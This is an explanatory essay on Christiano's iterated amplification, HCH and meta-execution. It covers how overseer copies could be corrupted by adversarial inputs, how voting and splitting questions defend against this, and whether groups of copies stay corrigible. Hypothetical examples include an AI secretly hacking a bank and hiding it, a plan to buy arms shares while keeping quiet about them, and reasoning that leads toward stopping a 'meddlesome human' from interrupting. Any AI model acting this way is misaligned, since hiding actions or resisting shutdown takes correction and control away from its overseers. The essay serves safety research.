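# Iterated amplification with simple subtasks, and whether the distilled agent stays universal

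## How iterated amplification works and where its human can fail

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor check unaided. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, set it out in essays from 2016 onward. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI. The AI then learns to give the answers they reached together, quickly and on its own. With help from the improved AI, the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

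The standard for a good answer comes only from the person, who decides how to split a question and how to use the answers to its parts. Nobody writes this standard down, so the method depends heavily on that person's judgement, including on questions unlike any they have seen before.

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a ready training signal, meaning the labels, demonstrations or scores from which a machine learns. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that the outcome of a Go game provides a signal and that people can provide one for labelling images or driving well. Neither source works for setting economic policy or guarding a large computer network, because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to judge and the results may take years to show. Developers then fall back on a proxy such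 as user satisfaction, and a system that optimizes the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes the same difficulty as a trade-off. An AI that learns from the long-run results of its actions can discover things no human knows, but it optimises a proxy. Training an AI to imitate a person keeps it within familiar human behaviour, which also prevents it from getting better than the person. Christiano proposes to keep training by imitation but improve what the AI imitates.

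### The loop

Write H for the human and X(t) for the agent after t rounds of training. Each round is then

X(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, X(t))).

Amplify(H, X(t)) is a procedure in which a human, H, answers a question Q with help from copies of the model X(t). H poses a smaller question, called a subquery, and a copy of X(t) answers it. H reads the answer, poses the next subquery, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer A. This is slow, so distillation uses ordinary machine learning to train one fast model on many pairs of Q and A, so that it can go straight from Q to A. To reduce the human's work, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict H's subqueries and final answer, and use it to produce most of the training pairs. The second model only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer human examples than learning the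 whole task would.

Take a question from the same paper: which of two designs for a public transit system is better?

In round one, X(0) gives random answers, so H ignores them and answers alone. H can offer only a snap judgement on the big question but does well on small ones, such as which design has the shorter average wait. X(1) learns to copy both kinds of answer, so after one round the agent is roughly a fast imitation of an unaided H.

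In round two, H gets the transit question again and asks copies of X(1) to compare the total costs, compare the usefulness of the designs, and look for risks in each. The copies reply about as well as H would have alone. H then weighs their replies, which takes value judgements such as how much disruption to accept for a cheaper line, and gives a better answer than before. X(2) learns to give that answer at once. In the same round, H also gets "compare the total costs" as a separate question and splits it into construction, maintenance and so on. The copies' answers on cost in round three therefore already build on one layer of splitting, and each round adds another.

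A toy problem from the paper's experiments shows the growth exactly. Let σ be a shuffle of 64 items, and ask where item x lands after k repetitions, written σᵏ(x). H can look up single steps, and knows that

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

with one extra lookup when the number of repetitions is odd. Alone, H manages two or three repetitions. If X learns those perfectly, H can reach anything from four to seven in round two by consulting X twice and looking up at most one step. Round three reaches 15, and round five reaches 63. H's own work never gets harder.

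Iterated amplification follows a similar pattern to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a slow search uses a neural network to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. But while Go games have winners, which provide an outside score, iterated amplification has no such score to correct the process if H splits questions badly.

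Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies working together need only be slightly better than one, since even a small improvement gives X something to learn from. Chi Nguyen's overview of the research programme, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), states that if amplification adds a to the agent's ability and distillation loses d, a round is worth running only when a > d.

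### The ideal behind the loop

According to Christiano, if distillation lost nothing, the process would converge to an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, which can consult further copies, without limit. At the time, Christiano thought this was the best available way to make precise the idea of a person's "enlightened judgment".

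HCH can be drawn as a tree of people. It does useful work only if each Hugh answers what he can and passes down questions smaller than his own. If a Hugh passes his question down unchanged, it keeps being passed down forever and nobody works on it.

Running the tree with real people is impractical. A commenter on the essay proposed a modest version with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thought each. One answer would require 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, who would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could pass around references to material without reading it. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was too, arguing that a single day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

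Distillation avoids running the whole tree by replacing each branch with one call to a model. If nothing goes wrong in training, X(1) stands in for a lone Hugh, X(2) for a Hugh with one layer of helpers, and after nine rounds H with ten calls to X(9) stands in for the entire ten-level tree. The model learns which answers the tree would give, but it may reach them by quite different means and need not contain anything tree-shaped.

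Christiano left open whether trainable versions of HCH would match the ability of the learning algorithms inside them, and whether they would keep reflecting the human's judgement. He saw a tension between the two, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve that human's interests. Most of the later debate about the scheme is over how much ability one has to give up to gain a given amount of safety.

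### The inductive hope

The case for safety is structured like a proof by induction. H is aligned. X(1) imitates H, so if distillation preserves alignment, X(1) is aligned. If H and aligned helpers form an aligned team, then Amplify(H, X(1)) is aligned, and so is X(2), which imitates it. The same two steps apply to every later agent, however capable. Cotra lists the two preservation properties as necessary for the scheme but probably not sufficient. She adds that some humans must be general enough reasoners that, given enough assistants, memory and time, they could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve.

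Whether the argument holds depends on what "aligned" means, and Christiano uses the word narrowly. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined intent alignment as the AI trying to do what its operators want it to do. Nguyen gives the example of a robot that has to paint a wall for someone who wants it blue. The robot is aligned if its goal is to paint the wall whatever colour the person wants, even if it wrongly guesses green or paints badly. In his comments on Nguyen's text, Christiano wrote that the scheme is meant to prevent intentional catastrophes and does not promise to prevent catastrophic mistakes. The danger from an aligned system that makes mistakes depends partly on where people choose to use it.

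This helps the induction a good deal, because a motive could plausibly survive many rounds in which knowledge and skill change greatly. But the argument then has to preserve something vague. If an agent's motives shift by one per cent each round, it is unclear whether the agent is still aligned after a hundred rounds.

Christiano's answer is corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and correct mistakes in the AI they have built, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Such an agent needs to predict that people object to deception and want the off switch to work, which Christiano thinks is fairly easy to learn, but it does not need a precise model of human values. A corrigible agent that helps build its successor will try to make the successor match the overseer's preferences better than it does itself, because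 the overseer would want that, so small errors tend to shrink. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than the balance beam others imagine.

If Christiano is right, the property passed from round to round can be approximate, and failures are distinct events that someone can look for. But he describes the essay's argument as informal, and he makes an exception for inputs unlike those the agent learned from. An agent that has learned corrigible reasoning can lose it on such inputs, and he says learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against that kind of failure.

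### The human as a learned system

The induction starts from the claim that H is aligned, and H learned too.

A machine learning system's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from, with their frequencies, and its performance often drops when inputs shift away from that range. An adversarial example is an input built to cause an error, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that a classifier mislabels although people see no change. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that there is little reason to think human values escape either problem, and he called the result "human safety problems". People formed their moral reactions in a small range of possible situations, and outside it those reactions may be close to arbitrary. For example, people did not form their gut feelings on cases like a computer game that turns out to have evolved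 creatures that seem sentient. Those feelings may be a poor guide to whether the game's owner may switch it off, whether saving the state first makes that acceptable, and whether it still does if the owner never means to resume the game.

Some of Dai's other examples don't require exotic technology. An AI could give people power faster than their moral habits adjust, or offer pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist. While sincerely trying to help, it could produce a philosophical argument that is wrong but almost impossible to resist. When somebody intends harm, attack looks easier than defence, because a manipulator can measure success by checking whether the target's behaviour has changed, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a blunter claim, that humans are "safe" only in the sense that they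 have passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

One fair objection is that people are more robust than image classifiers. They can notice when they are confused, and slow reasoning has served them well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in. Dai accepts that instinct and reflection check each other, but they can also fail together, and he suggests cults as an example of someone exploiting this. There is plenty of ordinary evidence for the milder failures. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an essay in the journal *Distill*, starts from the fact that people have limited knowledge and many biases, so the wording of a question affects the quality of the answer. The support for the extreme failure, in which an input turns a careful and cooperative overseer into a saboteur, is mostly analogy.

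Christiano agrees that people behave badly on some inputs. When a commenter on one of Dai's posts hoped to train such problems out of the people who supervise the AI, Christiano distinguished between the overseer, whose reasoning the AI learns from, and the user, whose wishes the finished AI serves. Nobody can replace the user with a better-trained one, and protecting users from bad influences is a large, separate problem. The overseer's weaknesses directly affect whether the AI is aligned at all, and designers have some control over who the overseer is and what inputs they see.

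Amplification makes those weaknesses more dangerous. In the ten-level tree, about 1.1 billion copies of one person each read an input. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of reading an input that corrupts it, the chance that at least one would be corrupted is about two in three. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real rate and the chances would not be independent, since copies of the same person share the same blind spots. A corrupting input might turn up by accident, or an adversary might plant it in a document that the system has to read.

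The structure then spreads the damage, because each copy's answer is read by the next copy up. A corrupted copy that wants to do harm can write its answer to corrupt the reader, who then does the same. One commenter on Christiano's HCH essay imagined this ending in a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. This fits the definition of HCH, since every Hugh answers as Hugh would with that machine. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when questions can loop back on themselves, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one. Distillation can also spread the damage, because if corrupted answers get into the training data, the next agent learns them and every copy of that agent starts out with them.

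Calling H "aligned" is therefore too strong, because we have only observed H behaving well on the kinds of questions H has met so far. The induction requires H to behave well on whatever the current agents send back, which changes every round. Christiano and colleagues face a harmless form of this problem in training, where they have to keep updating the model that predicts H because X's answers keep changing, but nothing comparable updates the human. Even if H always behaved well, small copying errors in the distillation step could compound over the rounds.

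Proposals for dealing with the overseer's weakness take three approaches. The first, Christiano's meta-execution, splits every question into pieces so simple that no copy needs judgement to handle one or reads enough to be corrupted. The second replaces the human with a machine or an explicit procedure that does the splitting and combining. The third lets the human read freely but widens the training distribution, so that the person, the agent or both encounter strange cases before anything depends on them.

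## Splitting a question until no piece needs judgement

A copy of the overseer can fail by chance or because of what it reads. Christiano treats these as separate problems because the remedy for chance failures doesn't protect against bad inputs. As an example of a chance failure, he imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification combines agents so that rare, independent failures like this cancel out. A bad input, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work, may make every copy that reads it stop cooperating. Christiano calls a sequence of messages that has this effect on an otherwise cooperative agent an attack. Security amplification combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any member, and meta-execution is his proposal for doing this.

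### Why voting stops accidents but not attacks

Engineers have long known how to deal with bad luck. R. E. Lyons (1962), writing about computer hardware, described three identical modules that feed a voting circuit, which passes on the majority's output. The arrangement fails only if at least two modules fail. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

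For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003. A further vote among three such groups fails less than once in three million.

Amplification needs something like this because it otherwise multiplies failures. Suppose H consults ten copies, each fails with probability 0.001, and one failure is enough to spoil the answer. The answer is then bad about one time in a hundred, and after a few more rounds most answers would be bad. If three such teams vote, the failure rate falls to about 0.0003, below the original 0.001. But if each copy fails with probability 0.01, the same round ends at about 0.026, above the original rate. In this example, voting offsets the added failures only if each copy fails less than about once in 300 times.

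Agents are also harder to combine than circuits, because there is often no single right answer for them to agree on. In Christiano's version, three agents discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each marks the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the most approved. If one agent is bad, picking at random from all three proposals would not lower the failure rate, so the two good agents have to recognise good proposals somewhat better than chance. This can fail if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers cannot agree, in which case the failure rate stays at one per cent. A bad agent much cleverer than the other two could also tip the choice between their proposals, and in a long task the winning first step may belong to a plan that only the agent that proposed it understands. Voting errors also limit reliability. L.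 J. Schulman (2003) restates John von Neumann's result that three-way votes cannot make a computation reliable if the voting component itself errs at least one time in six.

When the conditions are right, voting is very powerful. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model dealt with a single move, and the model saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away overlong or badly formatted answers, which tended to come from a model that had become confused. The run finished without an error, although the model, GPT-4.1-mini, was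 a fairly small one. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If one call in a thousand is wrong and k = 3, about one move in a billion goes wrong, so the whole run would fail about once in a thousand attempts. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes per run.

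This only works if the right answer is the most likely one on every move. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves and found no move it got wrong both times, which suggests most of its mistakes were random. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds to settle.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise condition for when more votes help on questions with a small number of possible answers. If a single call is more likely to give the right answer than the most popular wrong one, adding votes makes the group more likely to be right. If the wrong answer is more likely, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it, and the probability that it does approaches certainty. In tests with GPT-3.5, adding votes sometimes raised accuracy at first and then lowered it, because accuracy on the easy questions had little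 room to improve while accuracy on the hard ones kept falling.

An attack makes the wrong behaviour the most likely one. If it fools each copy with probability p = 0.9, a three-way vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³ = 0.972, so the vote does worse than a single copy. If it fools every copy, as an irresistible argument for sabotage would if shown to ten copies of Christiano, then p = 1 and the vote always fails, however many copies take part.

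Evidence from ordinary mistakes suggests that polling different models would not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different developers made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models. The vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Models that got a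 question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The models in these studies are less alike than copies of one distilled agent, and none of the studies involved an adversary, who would look for inputs on which the models fail together.

### Passing on what no copy reads

Since adding readers does not help, Christiano changes what each of them reads. He assumes that the complexity of questions can be measured, and that a group can answer any question by splitting it into less complex pieces until it reaches foundational questions, which are too simple to split. If every attack on an individual is more complex than the foundational questions, the group can keep splitting until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. A successful attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on one member. A group made of such groups would be even harder to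 attack, and after enough rounds of this grouping, nobody could build an attack complex enough to work.

This approach needs a way to split questions, a suitable measure of complexity, and reasons to think that the pieces get simpler and that the simplest ones are safe. The group must also behave well whenever its members do, which is a separate problem.

Meta-execution splits questions using messages, which consist of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A copy can pass a pointer on without opening it. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives a simple example. If H asks "What is [300] × [5019]?", with square brackets around the parts to replace with pointers, the copy that receives the question sees only "What is #1 × #2?". It can ask another copy whether #1 equals 1 without opening #1 itself, or it can open #2 and read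 5019.

A copy can do four things: open a pointer, create a new agent, send an agent a message and see the reply, or finish by writing its own reply. Each action except the last uses part of a budget of operations. The first copy might start with a billion, and a copy that sends a subquery must give it part of its own budget, so the work cannot go on forever. The final answer also comes out in small pieces. To get a string of text, one can ask for its first character and then for the rest of the string, and one can identify each character through yes-or-no questions.

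Messages and agents never change. Sorting a list produces a new list without altering the old one, and after an agent answers a question, the system keeps versions of the agent with and without memory of the exchange. Christiano's reason is that a copy should only have to know what an accurate and helpful reply would be. If copies edited shared notes, each would also have to know what all the others were using the notes for.

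A copy might be asked "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", where [a] points to an event it has not seen. It can still make progress, because a cause has to come before its effect. It asks "when did [a] happen?" and receives a pointer [d] to a date, then asks another copy whether [d] is later than 1929. If so, the answer is no. If not, the first copy can ask next what [a] led to. The copy that dates the event may open [a] and find a message with more pointers in it, such as "the failure of [b] in [c]", and can pass on [b] and [c] unopened. No copy has to see the event, the original question and the reasoning all at once.

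To show how this might stop an attack, Christiano imagines an agent that fails badly whenever it reads or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, no copy receives the sentence containing the phrase. One copy gets "the sentence with list of words [x]", others look at single words, and others assemble a description of the meaning, in which one pointer leads to "does not satisfy the property [z]" and another to the activity in question. One round can split a thousand-word message into sentences, and a later round can split those into words.

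The attacker can then no longer just send the phrase, but has to create a situation in which some copy produces it unprompted. The copies do not know which phrase to avoid, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes any particular odd phrase unlikely to appear. Voting can deal with the rare cases where it still does.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle this way, because at some point someone has to judge them. Christiano hopes that copies can do so abstractly, by asking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] and then reviewing the record of such steps. If a bad argument still seems convincing, one step may contain a trick that further splitting might remove. But someone might construct an argument that is convincing at every level, so that the record of how the copies judged it looks convincing too, and so does the record of that review. Christiano accepts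 that such an argument would limit how secure the method can be. He finds it hard to think of a plausible example, and he is not sure that a conclusion which survives so much checking should count as a mistake. That is not very reassuring, because an argument that exploits a blind spot shared by all the copies would survive the checking, just as it would survive a vote.

Some judgements cannot be split. A question that takes twenty seconds to pose may provoke a strong reaction that the person cannot explain, and a thought experiment about torture may provoke an irrational one. Christiano suggests asking many variants of the question, looking for reasons to distrust that particular reaction, and treating it as only one piece of evidence.

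He first published this discussion in 2016 and described it as vague and intuitive. In a later note, he wrote that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own.

### How quickly the pieces get simpler

For his measure of complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to make up a question at random, using any strategy that is not actively malicious. He might type random characters, or ask about an event in his life. Half of the time, he first makes up a question by this same process and then picks at random one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that he ends up with question Q, its complexity is

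k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Base-2 logarithms give complexity in bits, so a question that would come up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits. Complexity therefore measures how long someone would have to search to find a given question or attack.

Now take a subquery Q′ that can come from any of several parent questions Qi, each of which has N subqueries. Christiano can arrive at Q′ by choosing the subquery method, which has probability 1/2, landing on one of the parents, which has probability Σµ(Qi), and then picking Q′ out of that parent's N subqueries, which has probability 1/N. He could also have made up Q′ in some other way, so

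µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi)/2N.

A subquery like "when did [a] happen?" does well on this measure. It can arise from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" and a vast number of other questions. Each of these parent questions may be rare, but their probabilities add up. If a copy instead repeats most of its own question in the subquery, there may be only one possible parent. Under the formula, the subquery could then be up to 2N times rarer than that parent.

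The formula guarantees that a subquery is simpler than all its parents if no single parent has more than 1/(2N) of their combined probability. For N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so for the guarantee to apply, a person who sees only the subquery must have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. Since 32 = 2⁵, the subquery must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

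Some illustrative arithmetic, which is not Christiano's, shows how much computation this would take. Suppose that every subquery has 1,024 equally likely parents, so it discards 10 bits. The first 5 of those bits only secure the guarantee, and the other 5 make the subquery at least 32 times as probable as its parent, or 5 bits simpler. Start with one of 10³⁰ equally likely questions, which is about 100 bits, and split until the pieces come from a set of only 10⁸, which is about 27 bits. Removing the 73-bit difference takes 15 levels. With 16 subqueries at every step, the bottom level needs up to 16¹⁵ calls, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. At a million calls per second, that many would take more than 36,000 years.

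This is why the scheme needs distillation. With a trained model replacing each branch, a new question takes only 16 calls. Even with a million training questions per round, all fifteen rounds would use 240 million calls. But the system also picks up any weaknesses the learning process introduces. Christiano says security amplification with distillation removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human.

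The example's assumption of 1,024 parents at every level is optimistic. With 64 equally likely parents, each level would remove only 1 bit and the process would need 74 levels. With fewer than 32, the formula no longer guarantees any progress. Real parents are also not equally likely, and a single very common parent is enough to remove the guarantee. Christiano gives no figures for real questions, though he points out that a subquery may be simple for other reasons, in which case its parents hardly matter.

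He wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition" of the measure, and he expected a better one to turn up. He thought it would probably need a way of splitting questions in which the links between subqueries and parents form a small-set expander, a network where every small group of points has many links leading out of it. Such a network could not contain a small family of strange questions that split only into one another, where an attack might survive any amount of splitting.

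### How simple is simple enough

Even if the splitting works, the pieces still have to be harmless. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has been told about every danger anyone can think of. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack on such a person, but quite unsafe assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰. He did not know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

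He also estimated how much work it would take to check. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, writes about 200,000 a year, so ten people write two million. He guessed that if they tried to write dangerous questions, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random. One year of their work would then be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes 10⁸. Reaching 10³⁰ would take the team 5 × 10²⁰ years even at the best rate.

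What such a search would prove depends on what the 10⁸ refers to. Christiano wrote about testing a random sample of 100 million queries. If the sample contains no attack, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 100 million queries are attacks. But a full tree with 10¹⁸ calls would probably contain dozens of attacks even if they were a billion times rarer than that. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), reads 10⁸ as the number of different inputs an overseer is ever allowed to see. This reading makes for a much stronger safety argument, because testers could check every input, which would take 500 person-years at Christiano's pace, and the tree could then reuse them any number of times.

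He calls this restricted kind of overseer a low-bandwidth overseer. It may see only inputs from a small finite set, and that applies to the replies it gets as well as to the question. It can still pass on other material unread. A high-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each question and can read as much as the time allows. To show how little a low-bandwidth overseer sees, Saunders translates Christiano's two numbers into approximate amounts of text and image:

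| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

Typical English allows more words because it is predictable, and most combinations of words never occur in it.

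The lower limit is very tight if it covers everything one copy sees before it replies. The answers to 16 yes-or-no subqueries take up 16 of the 27 bits. That leaves about 11 bits for the question, enough to distinguish roughly 1,500 questions.

A limit of this size rules out attacks that don't fit in ten words, such as the long, seductive pieces of philosophy that worry Wei Dai. Some attacks do fit. "We know where your children are and what you did" is ten words of ordinary English. Christiano's example "not playing solitaire" is one of 10¹² possible three-word phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000. That number is outside the range he trusts but far below the number he distrusts. He concedes that if an agent broke down at a phrase as common as "one more", the method probably could not help it.

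Simple questions are therefore not inherently safe, because Christiano's measure of simplicity covers how easily someone would come up with a question, not how it affects the reader. The better argument is that simple questions are few enough to test, so designers can remove the ones that cause trouble, including the threat above. This works only if the testers notice the trouble. They could easily spot an overseer who panics, but one who has quietly come to believe that he should give slightly wrong answers could pass the test. Christiano proposed searching for attacks on a careful overseer. Going by intuition rather than search results, he said that he would be surprised if the search found one, and that he would then expect to be able to strengthen the overseer against it.

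### The security of low and high bandwidth

High-bandwidth overseers are much easier to imagine, since people already answer questions by reading and asking for help, but Saunders concludes that a system built on them cannot be both scalable and secure, because every added copy is another chance for corruption to enter and spread. A low-bandwidth copy can pass on only inputs from a permitted set. If testers have verified that nothing in that set corrupts an overseer, a copy that goes wrong by accident cannot corrupt the next one. An attack the testers missed could still spread from copy to copy.

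The risk of corruption grows with the size of the tree. If each high-bandwidth copy had a one in 10¹⁷ chance of becoming corrupted, a tree of 10¹⁵ copies would have about a one per cent chance of containing a corrupted one, while a tree of 10²⁰ copies would almost certainly contain many. In the discussion below Saunders's essay, commenters suggested running a high-bandwidth system only briefly, at a size where it is probably still safe, and having it design the low-bandwidth overseer that does all the later work. One objection raised in the discussion was that if the first system is already corrupted, its design for the overseer could contain the same attack, aimed at the people who check the design.

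Low bandwidth may also make malicious inputs harder for the system to detect and avoid, as Saunders has pointed out, because each copy sees very little. A person who reads a whole threatening letter can recognise the threat, but sixteen copies that each see only a few words may not.

According to Saunders, Christiano thought low bandwidth was the most likely answer to the overseer's security problems but did not rule out high bandwidth. It might be enough to train the distilled agent with methods that improve its worst-case behaviour, so that it becomes safer than the overseer it learned from. Meta-execution could also be useful to a high-bandwidth overseer, for example one who has time to read a chapter of a mathematics textbook but not to master the subject.

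Low bandwidth requires far more preparation. Before training starts, people have to know how to split tasks into tiny pieces safely and effectively, while a high-bandwidth overseer could work out at least some of that during training. Saunders became more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would work once he understood that it was meant to rely on low bandwidth.

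## Whether safe pieces make a safe whole

Even if the splitting works and no copy reads anything that corrupts it, Christiano's argument still depends on a group behaving corrigibly whenever all its members do. He called this an important open question and described two ways it could fail.

Not every bad result is a failure of this kind. Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a reply to Christiano, led to a long discussion in which Dai imagined telling an AI to make him some money. The AI hacks into his bank without leaving a trace, because it does not know that this is against his morals. Christiano regarded this as incompetence, but would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. William Saunders saw a failure of intent, because he thought an AI that arrives at such a plan has pursued a rough model of the user's morals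 too hard. The difference matters because a group can start by pursuing a rough model and end up hiding things from the user.

### Habits that spread

Along with answers, copies pass on ways of wording a question or deciding which evidence to trust, and other copies reuse some of these more than others. The group therefore selects for patterns that are likely to be reused, whatever else they do. Christiano worried that such patterns "may themselves become powerful incorrigible consequentialists", meaning that something carried in the messages, rather than any one copy, could start to steer towards an outcome of its own.

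A mild case might begin with a copy that ends its answers with "no further checks needed". This saves its readers part of their budgets, so they start adding the phrase too, without anyone deciding to stop checking. If each copy with the habit passes it to 1.1 others on average, one case grows to almost 14,000 after 100 steps, but if the average is 0.9, the habit almost certainly dies out. Someone who looked at a single exchange could not tell whether the habit was spreading or dying out.

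An attacker might also teach an early agent something that improves its work but slightly distorts its picture of the world. The distortion would steer the system only many rounds later, when it is already superhuman. A commenter suggested this attack in response to Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The commenter compared it to giving personal assistants the right ideas and waiting for them to start a communist revolution, but didn't explain how anyone could plan a distortion's effects so far ahead.

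Christiano thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably solve this first problem. Reliability amplification seems the less promising of the two, because voting removes rare, independent failures, and a habit that has spread is no longer rare or independent. Security amplification would have to split messages into pieces so small that the habit could not survive, even if later copies put the pieces back together. Christiano wrote that the biggest thing missing was a set of tools for analysing such groups, and that the subject felt "pretty complicated and confusing" to him.

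### Harmful optimisation from harmless questions

The second route can occur without a spreading habit or an attacker. A copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks another copy "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound sensible and get honest answers, but Christiano says the copy has now produced incorrigible behaviour by accident.

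In the discussion below Dai's essay, Saunders suggested how this could happen. Call the user's real values V and the group's description of them V\*, which will be imperfect. Suppose the user wants her savings to grow but refuses to own shares in arms manufacturers, and V\* mentions only growth. With some invented scores, the group's options might look like this:

| Plan | Score by V\* | Score by V |
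|---|---|---|
| Buy the fastest-growing fund, which holds arms shares, and keep quiet about them | 9 | 2 |
| Buy it and tell her, after which she sells it and pays a fee | 5 | 6 |
| Ask her first, after which she picks a slower fund | 6 | 8 |

The second copy chooses the first plan without any intent to deceive. It received V\* and a request for the best plan, and in its calculation it treats the user's objection only as an event that lowers the score.

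Saunders thought the trouble arises when the second question draws on a better model of the user than the first. The group knows enough to predict that she will object, but this knowledge is never added to its description of her values. He suggested that the procedure would be acceptable if both questions used the same model, if the first used the better one, or if the second copy optimised only mildly. Christiano disagreed, saying that the second question was not a good one to ask and would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user's preferences and very mild optimisation.

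Eric Langlois, another commenter on *Prize for probable problems*, pointed out that a group can easily slip into a search by asking, for one action after another, what it would lead to and how good that outcome would be. Suppose the copies judge well but mistake one terrible plan in 10,000 for the best they have ever seen. If they consider ten plans, the chance that at least one is such a plan is about 0.1 per cent. If they consider 100,000, they will almost certainly come across one, and the search will return it because it returns the plan with the highest rating. Langlois concluded that H would have to use the system very carefully, and doubted that anyone could practically write down the rules for doing so.

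### Keeping the user in every question

Christiano's fix is to change the second question to what the copy should do given that V\* is its best guess about the user's values. This gives the copy a reason to find out whether V\* is right, which it would not have if it only looked for the best plan according to V\*.

Dai had assumed that any description of the user's values would include uncertainty about them. Christiano replied that the description must also record that these are supposed to be the user's values. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants plan A and a 40 per cent chance that she wants plan B, and that a plan is worth 10 if she wants it and nothing otherwise. Choosing A straight away is worth 6 on average. Asking her first reduces the value by 1 but ensures the right choice, so it is worth 9. But if a copy sees only the two percentages and doesn't know that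 they are guesses about a person, it has no reason to think that her answer would settle anything. It would therefore expect asking to reduce the average value from 6 to 5.

This reason for asking also disappears when the group becomes overconfident. At 99 per cent confidence, acting at once is worth 9.9, while asking is still worth 9. Christiano therefore wants copies to watch the reasoning as well. A copy that works backwards from a goal may find that the next step is to make sure "this meddlesome human" cannot stop it. The copy should notice that this step is bad, even if it would help achieve the goal.

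Every subquery needs the same care. In Christiano's example, an agent that needs to make the user some toast should ask for the fastest way to do it corrigibly, not just the fastest way. Alternatively, it could ask for a fast way together with its pros and cons, which the copy should work out while it devises the method. He expected this to require a larger tree for the same performance, but hoped the trained agent would need little extra computation to run. Asked whether the wish to stay correctable could be present throughout the optimisation, he said he wasn't sure but that it looked doable.

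Meta-execution makes this harder, because the copy that takes a bad step may not be able to see what the step involves. Suppose one copy asks "what could interrupt [x]?" and another then asks "how can one prevent [y]?", where [x] points to the group's own work and [y] to the user switching it off. The copy that answers the second question can't tell from its wording that [y] involves the user. Adding the word "corrigibly" to every question barely raises the questions' complexity by Christiano's measure, since a word that appears in every question gives no clue to where a question came from. But to follow that instruction, the copy has to open [y] or ask another copy whether preventing [y] would reduce anyone's control. If copies routinely opened everything to be safe, they would undo the splitting of the task into small pieces.

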